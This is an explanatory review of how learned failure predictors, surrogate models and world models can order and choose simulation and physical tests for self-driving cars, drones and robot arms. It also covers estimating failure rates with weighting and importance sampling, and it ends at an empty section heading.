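Logistic regression transferred badly between the driving programs BeamNG.AI and Driver.AI, and so did the other classifiers in the first version of the SDC-Scissor study. When Birchler and colleagues trained four classifiers on Driver.AI's results and tested them on BeamNG.AI's, accuracy ranged from 35% to 45%, compared with an average of 68% for classifiers trained on BeamNG.AI's results.

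The four classifiers' accuracies are too low for their yes-or-no answers to give a useful order. BeamNG.AI failed on 45% of the roads, so a classifier that called every road a failure would be right 45% of the time and have an AUC of 0.5. None of the four was right more often than that, so their answers can't have had an AUC above 0.5. Naive Bayes was right 35% of the time, which means its AUC was at most 0.39, and running the roads it flagged first would have been worse than a random order.

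In the other direction, average accuracy fell from 49.1% to 47.8%, which the researchers describe as only slightly worse. However, the classifiers trained on Driver.AI's own results had little accuracy to lose, because they were hardly better than chance. When classifiers were trained on both programs' results together, average accuracy was about 55%. With only road features as input, a classifier trained on the pooled results mostly averages the two programs' behaviour.

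These experiments compare two unrelated programs, which probably differ more than two releases of the same program would. Birchler and colleagues explain that neither program had an earlier version to compare with. They also trained and tested a separate predictor for each of BeamNG.AI's risk settings, so their results don't show whether a predictor trained on a cautious setting would work on a reckless one.

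### How many failures carry over between versions

The best available figures on versions come from a study of training rather than testing. Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula*, trained a simulated driver by trial and error. Their library contains 65,494 scenarios on a straight three-lane highway, where one to four other vehicles try to make the car crash. The researchers ran the whole library before and after training, which amounts to testing an old and a new version on the same suite. Their published rates imply these shares of the library:

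| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 56% | 6% |
| Old version failed | 24% | 14% |

The new version is much safer, but about 30% of its failures, some 3,900 scenarios, are ones the old version passed. If a developer ran the old version's failures first and everything else afterwards, each group in random order, the AUC would be about 0.70 and the APFD about 0.66, compared with an APFD of 0.90 for a perfect order. Old failures are therefore a useful guide here, but the new failures would all be left in the second group.

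The old version in this comparison had not been trained at all, so the change was much larger than in a normal software update. (An appendix reports the untrained driver's results the other way round, with accidents in 62% of scenarios instead of 38%. The success rates before and after training fit together only with 38%.)

Some scenarios in the same library transfer poorly. Its makers had generated the scenarios to attack another driver, which crashed in 81% of them. The untrained driver crashed in only 38%, so the outcome must have changed in at least 43% of the library. Niu and colleagues think many scenarios were overfitted to the original driver. For example, an attack timed to hit one car can miss a slightly slower one.

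### Changing the simulator

A simulation that needs little compute is a poor guide to one that needs much more if the same scenarios are rarely dangerous in both. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap for two driving tasks.

The first task uses nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving situations. The test that needs less computation plays back the recording whatever the planner decides, and the one that needs more lets the planner's decisions affect what happens next. In the regions where failures occur, the playback results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with a model's predictions of the other test's results, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

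The second task is detecting vehicles in camera images, using real recordings from the KITTI dataset and computer-generated copies of them. The correlation was about 0.5, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

The researchers' method uses the cheap results only as far as they have proved informative. To estimate how badly the system will do in a scenario, it looks at similar scenarios:

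estimate = average of (ŷ − βs) over the n paired scenarios + average of βs over k others

Here s is the result of the cheap test and ŷ is the predicted result of the expensive one, with higher values meaning less safe. The weight β is larger when the two tend to rise and fall together, and close to zero when they are unrelated. Suppose ŷ averages 0.4 and s averages 0.3 over the paired scenarios, while s averages 0.5 over the others. With β = 0.6, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.52. The estimate rises from 0.4 because the other scenarios looked more dangerous in the cheap test, but it rises by less than the 0.2 difference in s.

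With the low-compute results, 24% of the scenarios selected in the KITTI task were failures, compared with 14% without them at the same sample size. These results helped little in nuPlan, where the correlation was weak.

*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) applies a similar idea to moving from simulation to a real machine. Its method searches for failures in simulation, then trains a failure predictor on a few real trials and uses the remaining trials to update the predictor.

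### Re-ranking during the run

Developers can update a ranking while the tests are running:

1. Run a first batch of tests on the new version, including some chosen at random.
2. Retrain the predictor with the new results.
3. Rescore all the tests that have not run yet.
4. Run the next batch from the top of the new order, and repeat until time runs out.

The first batch needs random tests because the old order would never start with test F. They also show how often the new version fails overall.

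Niu and colleagues' CLIC method follows a version of this loop. It creates an *individualised curriculum*, a set of training scenarios chosen to match one driver's current weaknesses. In each of ten rounds, the current driver runs 4,096 randomly chosen scenarios, 6% of the library. A small neural network learns from the results which scenarios end in an accident, then scores the whole library. CLIC draws 128 scenarios, favouring those with high scores, and the driver practises on them before the next round.

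In a separate check with the untrained driver, the network correctly predicted 88% of the outcomes it had not been trained on. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 62% of the time.

Niu and colleagues also planted a fault by making a trained driver less aware of vehicles ahead on its left. CLIC's only information about the fault came from the results of the test drives. The share of selected scenarios with a vehicle in that position rose from 17% to 28%. This suggests that retraining can direct tests towards a new fault, although the researchers didn't count how many extra failures the selected scenarios revealed.

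Waymo's BAMS experiment is closer to test prioritisation, and in it, results from the current planner were far more useful than old difficulty scores. Sinha and colleagues also report that the average time to collision fell from 5.0 seconds in the first batch, which was random, to 1.8 seconds in the second and 1.5 in the third. After 20 results, then, the model was already choosing much more dangerous segments.

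Updating helps most when there is time for only a few tests. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) compared strategies using a score that weights failures by their impact. After 50 of 824 trials, the best updating strategy had achieved 86% of the best possible score, compared with 24% for random choice. After 700 trials, the updating strategies had reached almost 100% and random choice about 81%.

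### Predicting the simulator's answer

The predictor in this loop is often a surrogate model of the simulator. It may predict a graded result, such as the smallest distance to another car, instead of only pass or fail.

SAMOTA, which Haq and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses surrogates to choose which candidate tests to run in full simulation. *On the Benefits of Semi-Supervised Test Case Generation for Simulation Models* (2023) describes two stages. In the first, SAMOTA uses global surrogates, trained on all the results so far, to pick the most promising candidate for each safety requirement that no test has yet violated. In the second, it groups candidates into clusters and trains a local surrogate for each, which can model a small region in more detail. SAMOTA creates its own candidates, but a developer could use the same kind of surrogate to choose from a fixed suite.

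Surrogates need a reasonably compact description of the test. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) uses tests made of up to 2,500 successive actions and argues that surrogates can't be expected to predict their results accurately. CLIC's network handles 2,406 input numbers, but all its scenarios take place on the same kind of straight road.

A surrogate is also limited to the quantities in its input. Parashar and Fan point out that such methods take the scenario's parameters as given, and mention a standard braking test that varies only the speeds of the two cars. If the new version brakes badly in roadworks, retraining the surrogate on those speeds will not reveal the fault.

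### Choosing tests by risk and uncertainty

Always running the test with the highest predicted risk is unreliable because the model may be badly wrong about tests unlike those in its training data. *Bayesian active learning* estimates how uncertain each prediction is and uses that uncertainty to choose the next test.

The Gaussian processes in BAMS calculate the uncertainty from similarity. Suppose results are scaled so that 0 is average and most lie between −2 and 2, and the model has seen one result, y. For a scenario whose similarity to it is k, between 0 and 1:

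prediction = k × y

uncertainty = √(1 − k²)

If y is 2, a scenario with a similarity of 0.9 gets a prediction of 1.8 with an uncertainty of 0.44. A scenario with a similarity of 0.1 gets a prediction of 0.2 with an uncertainty of 0.99, so the one result is almost no help in predicting its outcome. When there are more results, the model also uses similarity to combine them.

To return to the six roads, suppose the new version has driven road A and passed. The model lowers the risk for B, which is similar. The developer has also told the model to trust the old results less, so it is unsure about F, a kind of road that the new version has not driven. Its predictions might now be:

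| Test | Predicted risk | Uncertainty | Risk + uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

A developer who chose by risk alone would run B next and find a failure that the old version also had. Choosing by risk plus uncertainty would lead them to run F instead and find the new fault. If F had passed, they would have used one test but gained data on long straights for the model.

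The ranking depends on the weight given to uncertainty. If the developer multiplies uncertainty by 0.5 before adding it, B ranks first again. F ranks first only when the weight is above 0.8.

Whether the ranking still works also depends on how the model treats old results. If it counted them as results of the new version, the many safe drives on long straights might lead it to give test F a risk of 0.03 and an uncertainty of 0.02. Even a rule that favours uncertain tests would then leave F until last. After a change, the model therefore has to discount old results or learn mainly from new ones.

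BAMS instead picks the batch of tests that should most reduce the average remaining uncertainty across all segments. A segment with probability q of failing has a remaining uncertainty of q(1 − q), which is largest at q = 0.5. BAMS therefore uses its early tests to learn where failures are, and a developer can use what it has learned to sort the remaining segments.

*Cost-aware Discovery of Contextual Failures using Bayesian Active Learning* (Parashar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds feedback from a human expert to the surrogate, so that the search can target failures with different causes. In the CARLA simulator, the method found cases where a vision system missed objects because of bad light, long distance or both.

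### Drifting towards failures already known

If the test with the highest predicted risk always runs first, the model learns mostly about failures it already predicts, because each failure raises the scores of similar tests and those run next. Duplicate failures are a problem for any learned ranking, but retraining can produce more of them.

The KITTI experiment shows the effect clearly. The 2026 study by Parashar and colleagues compares the full method, which also favours unfamiliar scenarios, with versions that lack some of its parts:

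| How the method chose scenarios | Share that failed | Share that failed severely | Spread of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Unfamiliar scenarios only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |

Spread is the average distance between the failures, so a low value means they are alike. Choosing by risk alone found the most failures, but they were also the most alike. It found fewer severe failures too, although the differences in severe failures are small and may be due to chance.

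In nuPlan, exploration also increased the total number of failures found. The version without it kept returning to the same failures. After 20 random scenarios and 150 more chosen in batches of five, about 32% of the full method's scenarios had failed, compared with 27% for BAMS and 21% to 23% for random choice.

Sinha and colleagues saw something similar with the *cross-entropy method*, which keeps shifting its choices towards the worst results so far. Its third batch had an average time to collision of 2.2 seconds, compared with a less dangerous 3.2 seconds for the version of BAMS without lower-compute simulations. But the cross-entropy method went on to find only 10% of the failures, while that version of BAMS found 39%, because the cross-entropy method had concentrated on a few kinds of failure.

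Filtering can cause the same problem. After its first 60 roads, the version of SDC-Scissor that kept retraining learned only from roads it had predicted would fail. It recognised 59% of the failing roads, compared with 82% for the version trained beforehand on thousands of roads. At the 59% rate, about 176 of the 588 roads it rejected would have failed. If it wrongly classified some type of road as safe, it never tested one and so could not correct the mistake.

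### What updating costs

Retraining a simple model such as SDC-Scissor's takes almost no time. Larger models take longer, and Gaussian processes become much slower as results accumulate, because the time needed for the basic calculation grows with the cube of the number of results. Parashar and colleagues report that BAMS became less effective over the 170 tests in nuPlan, which they attribute to this poor scaling.

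Choosing the next tests can take more computation than retraining. BAMS compares every candidate with every other, which means about two billion pairs for Waymo's 44,911 segments. Splitting the segments into six clusters and comparing only within each cluster reduces the work by a factor of up to 36.

Getting enough new results is often the slower part. In CLIC, evaluating the driver and choosing scenarios took less than 17% of the roughly six hours needed for ten rounds, but its highway simulator is very fast. At a minute per test, a single round of 4,096 tests would need 68 machine-hours, most of the 80 that ten machines provide in a night.

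A small first batch of tests may contain no failures. If 1% of the tests fail, 20 random tests have an 18% chance of including at least one failure, so a model trained on passes and failures would usually have no failures to learn from. A graded result helps because it separates near misses from easy passes. For lane keeping, the developer could record how far the car drifted from the centre of its lane.

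Finally, updating the ranking makes it harder to run tests in parallel. With a fixed order, each machine takes the next test as soon as it is free. If the ranking is updated after each batch, machines may sit idle until the slowest test finishes. For example, if ten machines run a batch in which nine tests take one minute and one takes five, the machines are busy for only 14 of 50 machine-minutes. Rescoring whenever a machine becomes free avoids the wait, but the model then scores the remaining tests without the results of those still running.

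Larger batches waste less time but give the model fewer chances to learn, and the top-ranked tests in a batch may be nearly identical. Parashar and colleagues therefore divide the risky candidates into one group for each place in the batch and run one test from each group. When they took the top candidates instead in the KITTI task, the share of failures was similar (22%, compared with 24% with grouping), but the spread of those failures was lower (0.58, compared with 0.78).

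## Does the approach work for drones, mobile robots and robot arms?

Models can predict some failures of drones and robot arms, but hardly anyone has measured whether using these predictions helps testers find failures sooner. In the closest result, a drone flew dangerously close to an obstacle in 42% of simulations when a learned model chose the obstacle layouts, compared with about 10% when a random generator did. Studies of robot arms mostly compare predicted success rates with real ones. None of the work described here used a trained model to order a fixed set of tests and then measured how early the failures came.

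### One robot and one operator

Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, ran 2,331 physical trials with a robot arm. Each took about a minute, including setup for the next one. At that pace, one robot and one operator can run 480 trials in an eight-hour day, while ten computers can run 4,800 one-minute simulations overnight. A wasted physical trial takes up both robot and operator time, so a good test order could save more per test than it does in simulation.

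Robot developers also have fewer results to learn from. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that evaluations of robot arms often use only 10 to 60 trials, whereas SensoDat contains more than 32,000 drives. The tasks vary more, too. A list of points can describe any road, but no equally simple description covers both picking up a cup and closing a laptop. *CLIFT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, notes that nobody can reset a physical scene exactly. Small differences in lighting, object positions or wear can make a task much harder or easier.

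Liao and colleagues tested whether a model could choose better trials for a robot arm than random choice. The arm was controlled by a *policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The model used the object's position, the height of the table and the camera angle to predict how far the arm would get with its task. After 30 random trials, it chose each new trial to be as informative as possible. It typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random choice reached within 100.

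That accuracy refers to a map of where the policy does well and badly. The researchers didn't measure how soon the tests found failures, and a method that looks for uncertain results may skip trials that are almost sure to fail.

### Predicting how close a drone will fly

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) tested PX4-Avoidance, which steers drones around obstacles. Each test case consists of a flight mission and two box-shaped obstacles. Five numbers describe each obstacle: its width, height, rotation and two coordinates. A small neural network uses these ten numbers to predict the smallest distance between the drone and an obstacle during the flight.

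The researchers simulated 2,716 random layouts on one straight mission and trained the network on 80% of them. To use the network on another mission, their program picks one stretch of the route, then shifts and rotates the obstacles until that stretch lines up with the training mission.

The program generates many random layouts and keeps those with the smallest predicted distances. It then swaps some of them for more varied ones and simulates only the final shortlist. On three missions, the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 375 of 900 simulations, compared with 265 of 2,716 for the generator that made the training data.

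This does measure the discovery of dangerous flights, but the comparison favours the model in two ways. The two rates come from different missions, and the 900 simulations don't include the 2,716 used for training. If random layouts were equally dangerous on the three missions, 3,616 random simulations would find about 350 close passes, almost as many as the 375 found with the model. The model therefore saves simulations mainly if the developer reuses it for further missions.

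Its predictions also get worse on new missions. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.50 metres on the training mission but 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on the others, which is large compared with the 1.5-metre limit. The mission with the 0.71-metre error crosses the obstacle area once. The other two cross it two and three times, so the drone can meet the obstacles again on a stretch that the model ignores. Even so, 34% and 42% of the simulations on those two missions were dangerous, so the inaccurate predictions still helped to find risky layouts.

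### The drone contests reward new tests, not a good order

Annual contests for drone testing began in 2024. Competing tools create obstacle layouts, using up to 200 simulations per mission in 2024 and 100 since then. A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, 2 points within a metre and 1 point within 1.5 metres. The organisers divide the points by the flight time and by the square of the number of obstacles, and also reward variety.

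Since 2025, each tool has chosen the 20 tests that count. This is the closest the contests come to prioritisation, but a tool can simulate its tests before choosing.

Shrinah and colleagues scored their method by the rules of all three years. It would have come first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026. Under the 2025 rules, 58 of its 60 tests were dangerous again when the researchers repeated them. The researchers had picked those tests from earlier simulations, so this shows that the close passes were repeatable. It doesn't measure how accurately the network predicted them.

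*Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes the runner-up under the 2025 rules, a program that didn't use a trained model. The program puts one obstacle in the drone's way and a second at right angles to it, which forces the drone into an S-shaped path, and then checks the layouts with a simple hand-written simulator. Only 24 of its tests counted as dangerous, compared with 58 for the learned model, although it scored slightly higher on one of the three missions.

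### Erratic steering as a warning

Another approach is to look for signs of trouble during the flight. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) studied whether drones steer erratically before they get into danger. Their tool, Superialist, monitors the heading that the obstacle-avoidance software sets for the drone.

Superialist works like SelfOracle, but its network (an *autoencoder*) tries to reproduce these directions instead of camera images. The researchers trained it on five-second stretches of ordinary flight, well away from obstacles. A large error over several stretches in a row triggers a warning.

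Three of the researchers labelled 731 simulated flights as safe or unsafe by looking at plots of the paths. The warnings matched those labels as follows:

| Test set | Flights | Unsafe flights | Share of warnings that were right | Share of unsafe flights with a warning | AUC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More varied layouts | 189 | 13% | 43% | 52% | 0.71 |
| Layouts from an earlier study | 542 | 25% | 74% | 87% | 0.88 |

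On average, the first warning came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle. But the labellers saw no erratic steering in 36% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 11% in the second, so erratic steering can't reveal every danger. The same people judged safety and steering from the same plots, which may have made the two seem more closely related than they are.

Khatiri and colleagues measured the accuracy and timing of warnings, not whether failures were found earlier. Superialist can't order tests that haven't run, because it needs data from the flight. But a developer could use it on finished flights to choose layouts to vary. In 59 of the 731 flights, the drone steered erratically but stayed safe, and small changes to those layouts might well produce failures. The study didn't try this, which would resemble Foresee's search for near misses in driving tests.

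### What engineers of a walking robot asked for

For mobile robots, the best evidence about working practice comes from ANYbotics, a Swiss company that makes four-legged inspection robots. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues adapted a drone-testing tool called Surrealist for the company (*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, 2025). Surrealist starts from a simple layout, such as a corridor, and repeatedly moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to bring the robot closer to them. It creates tests by search and does not use a trained failure predictor.

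The researchers generated 429 tests against one experimental navigation program, which reached its goal in 40% of them. A second program succeeded in 71% of the same tests. When Surrealist generated a new suite against the second program, it succeeded in 68% of those tests. The old tests therefore revealed nearly as many of the second program's failures as the new ones, although the robot's safety system had to stop it in 11% of the new tests, compared with 8% of the old ones.

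ANYbotics then used the tool for six months, and eight of its engineers answered a survey. All eight considered it useful for regression testing, and 71% of those who answered the question found it very valuable for prioritising physical tests. Only three of the eight had used the tool themselves. The study doesn't report how many physical trials the tool saved or how much sooner engineers found failures. During the six months, field tests revealed two new types of failure, which the researchers then tried to reproduce in simulation.

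The engineers asked for:

- more realistic sensor noise
- stairs, ramps, and irregular or moving obstacles
- automatic conversion of real failures into simulated tests
- a side-by-side view of two runs, and confidence intervals for success rates

Although the list doesn't include a better test order, automatic conversion would help anyone training a failure predictor, because it could turn every failure in the field into a labelled example.

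### Predictive red teaming: editing what the robot sees

One way around the shortage of past failures is to look for situations unlike those in the policy's training data. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, do this with a method called RoboART. It predicts how well a robot arm will work under changed conditions, such as blue lighting, without setting up those conditions. It has four steps:

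1. An image generator edits ordinary camera images to show the new condition. It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. The policy turns each edited image into an embedding. RoboART measures how far this is from the embeddings of the most similar ordinary images, using the 5 or 10 nearest.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold, RoboART flags the image as unusual.
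4. The predicted success rate is the share of images that it didn't flag.

RoboART sets the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags as unusual is about the same as the policy's normal failure rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, RoboART flags about 35% of ordinary images. If it then flags 80 of 100 images with blue lighting, it predicts a success rate of 20% under that lighting.

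Majumdar and colleagues tested two grasping policies, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations, under twelve conditions: three colours of light, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person standing near the table, and a different table height. For each condition, they edited 100 images and ran at least 20 physical trials per policy.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
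| Correlation between predicted and real rankings | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error of the predicted success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The first policy combines a conventional path planner with a learned controller, and the second is entirely learned. The researchers consider errors below 0.19 roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That threshold seems generous for the second policy, because chance alone would shift a measured success rate near 50% by only about 0.09 on average.

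RoboART correctly predicted the surprising result that moving the table up or down by a few centimetres would reduce the success rate more than having a person near it. The new height cut the rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference.

The study measured only prediction accuracy, but its results suggest how much time ordering the tests could save. If the 12 conditions, with 20 trials each, were tested in random order, an average of 110 trials would come before those with the new table height. RoboART ranked this condition among the worst three for the first policy, so testing the predicted worst conditions first would put at most 40 trials before it. At a minute per trial, the operator would reach it more than an hour sooner on average.

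The researchers also collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to perform worst. After the policy was trained further on them, its success rate rose two- to sevenfold in those conditions. It also rose two- to fivefold in other lighting and background conditions, so extra data from almost any unusual condition might have helped. The researchers did not test this by collecting demonstrations in randomly chosen conditions for comparison.

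RoboART can't detect changes that don't show in an image, such as a heavier object that looks the same. It also examines only the first moment of each trial, and its edits can be unrealistic. For example, when it edits the lighting, the shadows stay the same.

### Running the policy inside a generated video

A world model that generates video can predict a whole trial instead of only judging its first image. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) tested policies for a two-armed robot inside a version of the video generator Veo 2 retrained on robot data. The policy receives images from four cameras and chooses the robot's next movements. Veo then generates what the cameras would show, the policy responds to those images, and this repeats for eight seconds. A person watches the video and decides whether the robot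 succeeded.

The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials. The model ranked the eight versions of the policy accurately, but the success rates it predicted were too low.

Ranking the conditions for one policy is closer to prioritisation. The team edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth, a small toy, a large toy or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86, but with so few conditions this is only moderate evidence. The videos also revealed a reason for failure, as the robot was told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana.

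The video model also revealed dangerous behaviour that would be risky to look for on a real robot. In one generated scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt the scenes with props, the real robot did the same, so the model had revealed these failures before any physical trial. However, the team doesn't report how often a predicted danger failed to appear in reality, or compare the search with any other order of tests.

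Veo sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, especially when the gripper handles small things. Eight seconds is also too short for many tasks.

### Good success rates don't guarantee a good test order

Later video models predict success rates more accurately. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 with real results over 12 combinations of policy and task, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.98 over six policies and 540 trials. The correlation was slightly lower for *PlayWorld* (2026), at 0.88, and *ViTacWorld* (2026), at 0.86. *ViTacWorld*'s predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average.

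These figures show whether a model can tell good policies from bad ones. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) makes this kind of agreement its main goal. Test prioritisation instead requires predicting which tests one particular policy will fail. If a policy fails 10 of 20 trials and the video model predicts that it will fail the other 10, the predicted success rate is right, but the resulting test order is the worst possible.

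*ViTacWorld* acknowledges that its results don't establish agreement on single trials. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) checked this on 105 trials. Its published percentages imply that 96 trials failed in reality, and that the model correctly predicted 89 of these failures but only 3 of the 9 successes. Used as a yes-or-no ranking, these predictions have an AUC of 0.63. About 94% of the predicted failures were real, but 91% of all trials failed, so running the predicted failures first would hardly have helped.

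For finding failures, the worst mistake is a video that shows success when the real robot would fail. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that an existing model showed tasks as completed after the gripper had missed the object. Training the model on failures can reduce the problem. According to the trend lines in *ProWorld*, a policy that always fails would get a predicted success rate of about 18% from a model trained without failure data and about 11% from one trained with it.

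The most demanding check is *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven video models against a conventional robot simulator. It selected 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points, for example because an object was in a slightly different position. The models had to predict which scene in each pair was harder. The best model got 69% of the pairs right for changes of position, 59% for changes of orientation and 76% for changes of size. Rerunning the simulator gave the right answer for at least 95% of pairs.

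In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to zero. Of the seven models, four predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

Across all pairs and models, 95% of predictions understated the size of the change. Understating changes wouldn't by itself spoil the order of the tests, but getting their direction wrong does. The models often got the direction wrong, even though the researchers had chosen the pairs for their large differences.

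## What can a prioritised test run show about safety?

A prioritised run can show that the driving software fails in particular scenarios, so engineers can fix the faults. If the run stops early, it can't show how often the software fails overall, because the riskiest tests ran first and made the failure rate far too high. Developers can correct for this by also running some tests chosen at random and weighting the results. If they run only the top of the list, they can't tell how many of the skipped tests would have failed.

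### Finding faults and estimating a failure rate

ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), distinguishes testing to find failures or challenge the system from testing to provide evidence for a safety or legal argument.

If a car leaves its lane in simulation, that is a failure whether a model or a person chose the road. But the choice of tests matters a great deal when measuring a failure rate, unless the developer runs the whole suite, in which case the order doesn't affect the rate.

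Suppose a developer has 10,000 scenarios, all equally likely in real driving. A failure predictor ranks them, and the developer runs the top 500, of which 40 fail. The developer then runs 500 drawn at random from the other 9,500, and one fails.

| Group | Scenarios | Tests run | Failures seen | Weight of each test | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ranking | 500 | 500 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
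| Everything else | 9,500 | 500 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 41 | – | 59 |

The raw failure rate of 41 out of 1,000, or 4.1%, is much too high for the whole suite, because half of the tests came from its riskiest twentieth. To correct for this, each test gets a *weight*, which is the number of scenarios it represents. The developer ran every top-ranked scenario, so each of those tests has a weight of 1. Each random test has a weight of 9,500/500 = 19. The weighted estimate is therefore (40 + 19)/10,000, or 0.59%.

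If the true rate is 0.59%, 1,000 tests drawn at random from the whole suite would find about six failures, compared with 41 when the tests are split this way. The standard error of the estimate would also be slightly higher, at 0.23 percentage points instead of 0.18. This gain in precision depends on a good predictor. With a useless one, the standard error would be about 0.32 points, because half of the tests would go to a twentieth of the scenarios that were no more likely to fail than the rest.

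### How much can one failure tell us?

The estimate of 19 failures in the lower part of the ranking comes from a single failed test. If that test had passed, the overall estimate would have been 0.40%, and if one more test had failed, it would have been 0.78%. A 95% confidence interval for the number of failures among the 9,500 scenarios runs from 1 to about 100, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.41% to about 1.4%.

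Even if all 500 random tests had passed, up to about 57 of the 9,500 scenarios could still fail, which is more than the 40 failures the predictor found. This estimate uses the *rule of three*, which gives 3/n as an approximate upper limit for the failure rate, with 95% confidence, when none of n random tests fails. For 500 tests, the limit is 0.6%. If the true failure rate is q, the chance that all 500 tests pass is (1 − q)^500, which drops to 5% when q is about 0.6%.

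The estimate also applies only to the version that the developer tested. A fix can cause new failures elsewhere, so a new version needs a new random sample. Even if engineers fix all 41 known failures, the developer can't just subtract them and report a rate of 0.18%.

### Scenarios are not equally likely

The discussion so far has treated all scenarios as equally likely, but on real roads some occur far more often than others. ISO calls how often a scenario occurs its *scenario exposure*. According to the standard, a concrete scenario, with exact values for every speed and distance, has a probability of zero, so developers have to estimate exposure for groups of similar scenarios.

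Exposure can change the result completely. Suppose the top-ranked 500 scenarios make up 0.5% of real driving instead of 5%. With the same test results, 8% of them fail and 0.2% of the others do, so the failure rate is

0.005 × 8% + 0.995 × 0.2% = 0.24%

More than four fifths of that risk now comes from the low-ranked scenarios, where the developer has seen just one failure. The 40 failures the predictor found contribute only 0.04 percentage points.

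Nobody can do this calculation for SensoDat because there is no record of how often a car would meet its computer-generated roads. A weighted estimate would describe only the test suite.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* applies the same correction without dividing the scenarios into two groups. Every scenario x has a probability p(x) of occurring in real traffic and a probability q(x) of being drawn for testing. The developer makes q higher for scenarios that look dangerous, then gives each failing test the weight p(x)/q(x):

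estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the failing tests

N is the number of tests. For example, suppose another car cuts in sharply in 1% of real situations, but cut-ins make up half of the developer's tests. Each cut-in has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and every other test has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If 50 cut-ins fail in 1,000 tests and nothing else does, the estimate is 50 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.1%. One failure among the other tests would add about 0.2 percentage points, roughly tripling the estimate.

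Importance sampling is attractive because plain random sampling needs so many tests when failures are rare. Estimating a failure probability p with a relative error of ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) tests. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) gives the example of a probability of 0.001 and a relative error of 1%, which requires ten million samples. An early driving application, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016), used importance sampling to make crashes more common in simulated lane changes while keeping the estimate statistically correct.

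O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied rare-event simulation to complete driving systems in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. The tested car shared about two kilometres of simulated motorway with five other vehicles, whose behaviour came from models trained on videos of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. They used the cross-entropy method to shift the other vehicles' starting positions, speeds and driving styles away from normal traffic and towards danger. After many rounds, the method produced scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it were 20% faster.

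Dangerous runs became 2 to 20 times as common as with plain sampling. The saving in tests is smaller and depends on what one counts. The researchers tuned the method on a driving system that used laser sensors but no camera. For that system, the published standard errors imply that 100,000 weighted runs gave as precise an estimate as 95,000 to 360,000 plain ones. But the program had already used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) to learn where the danger was, which is more than the weighting saved.

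For a second system, which also used camera images, learning took only 20,000 runs and the estimate took 50,000 more. At three of the four thresholds, plain sampling would have needed about four to eight times those 50,000 runs to be as precise. At the fourth, where the events were least rare, importance sampling was less precise than plain sampling.

All four weighted estimates for the second system are lower than the plain ones, with 0.019% against 0.043% at one threshold. That gap is hard to explain by chance alone. The program may have learned to favour some kinds of danger and rarely produce others. Failures it rarely produces have very large weights, so when none of them turns up, the estimate is too low. The standard error is also too low, which makes the result look more precise than it is.

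O'Kelly and colleagues also stress that the estimate is meaningful only if the model of normal traffic is accurate. With a poor model, the method can still find dangerous scenarios, and engineers can then use p(x) to help decide which to fix first.

### A sorted list rules out the correction

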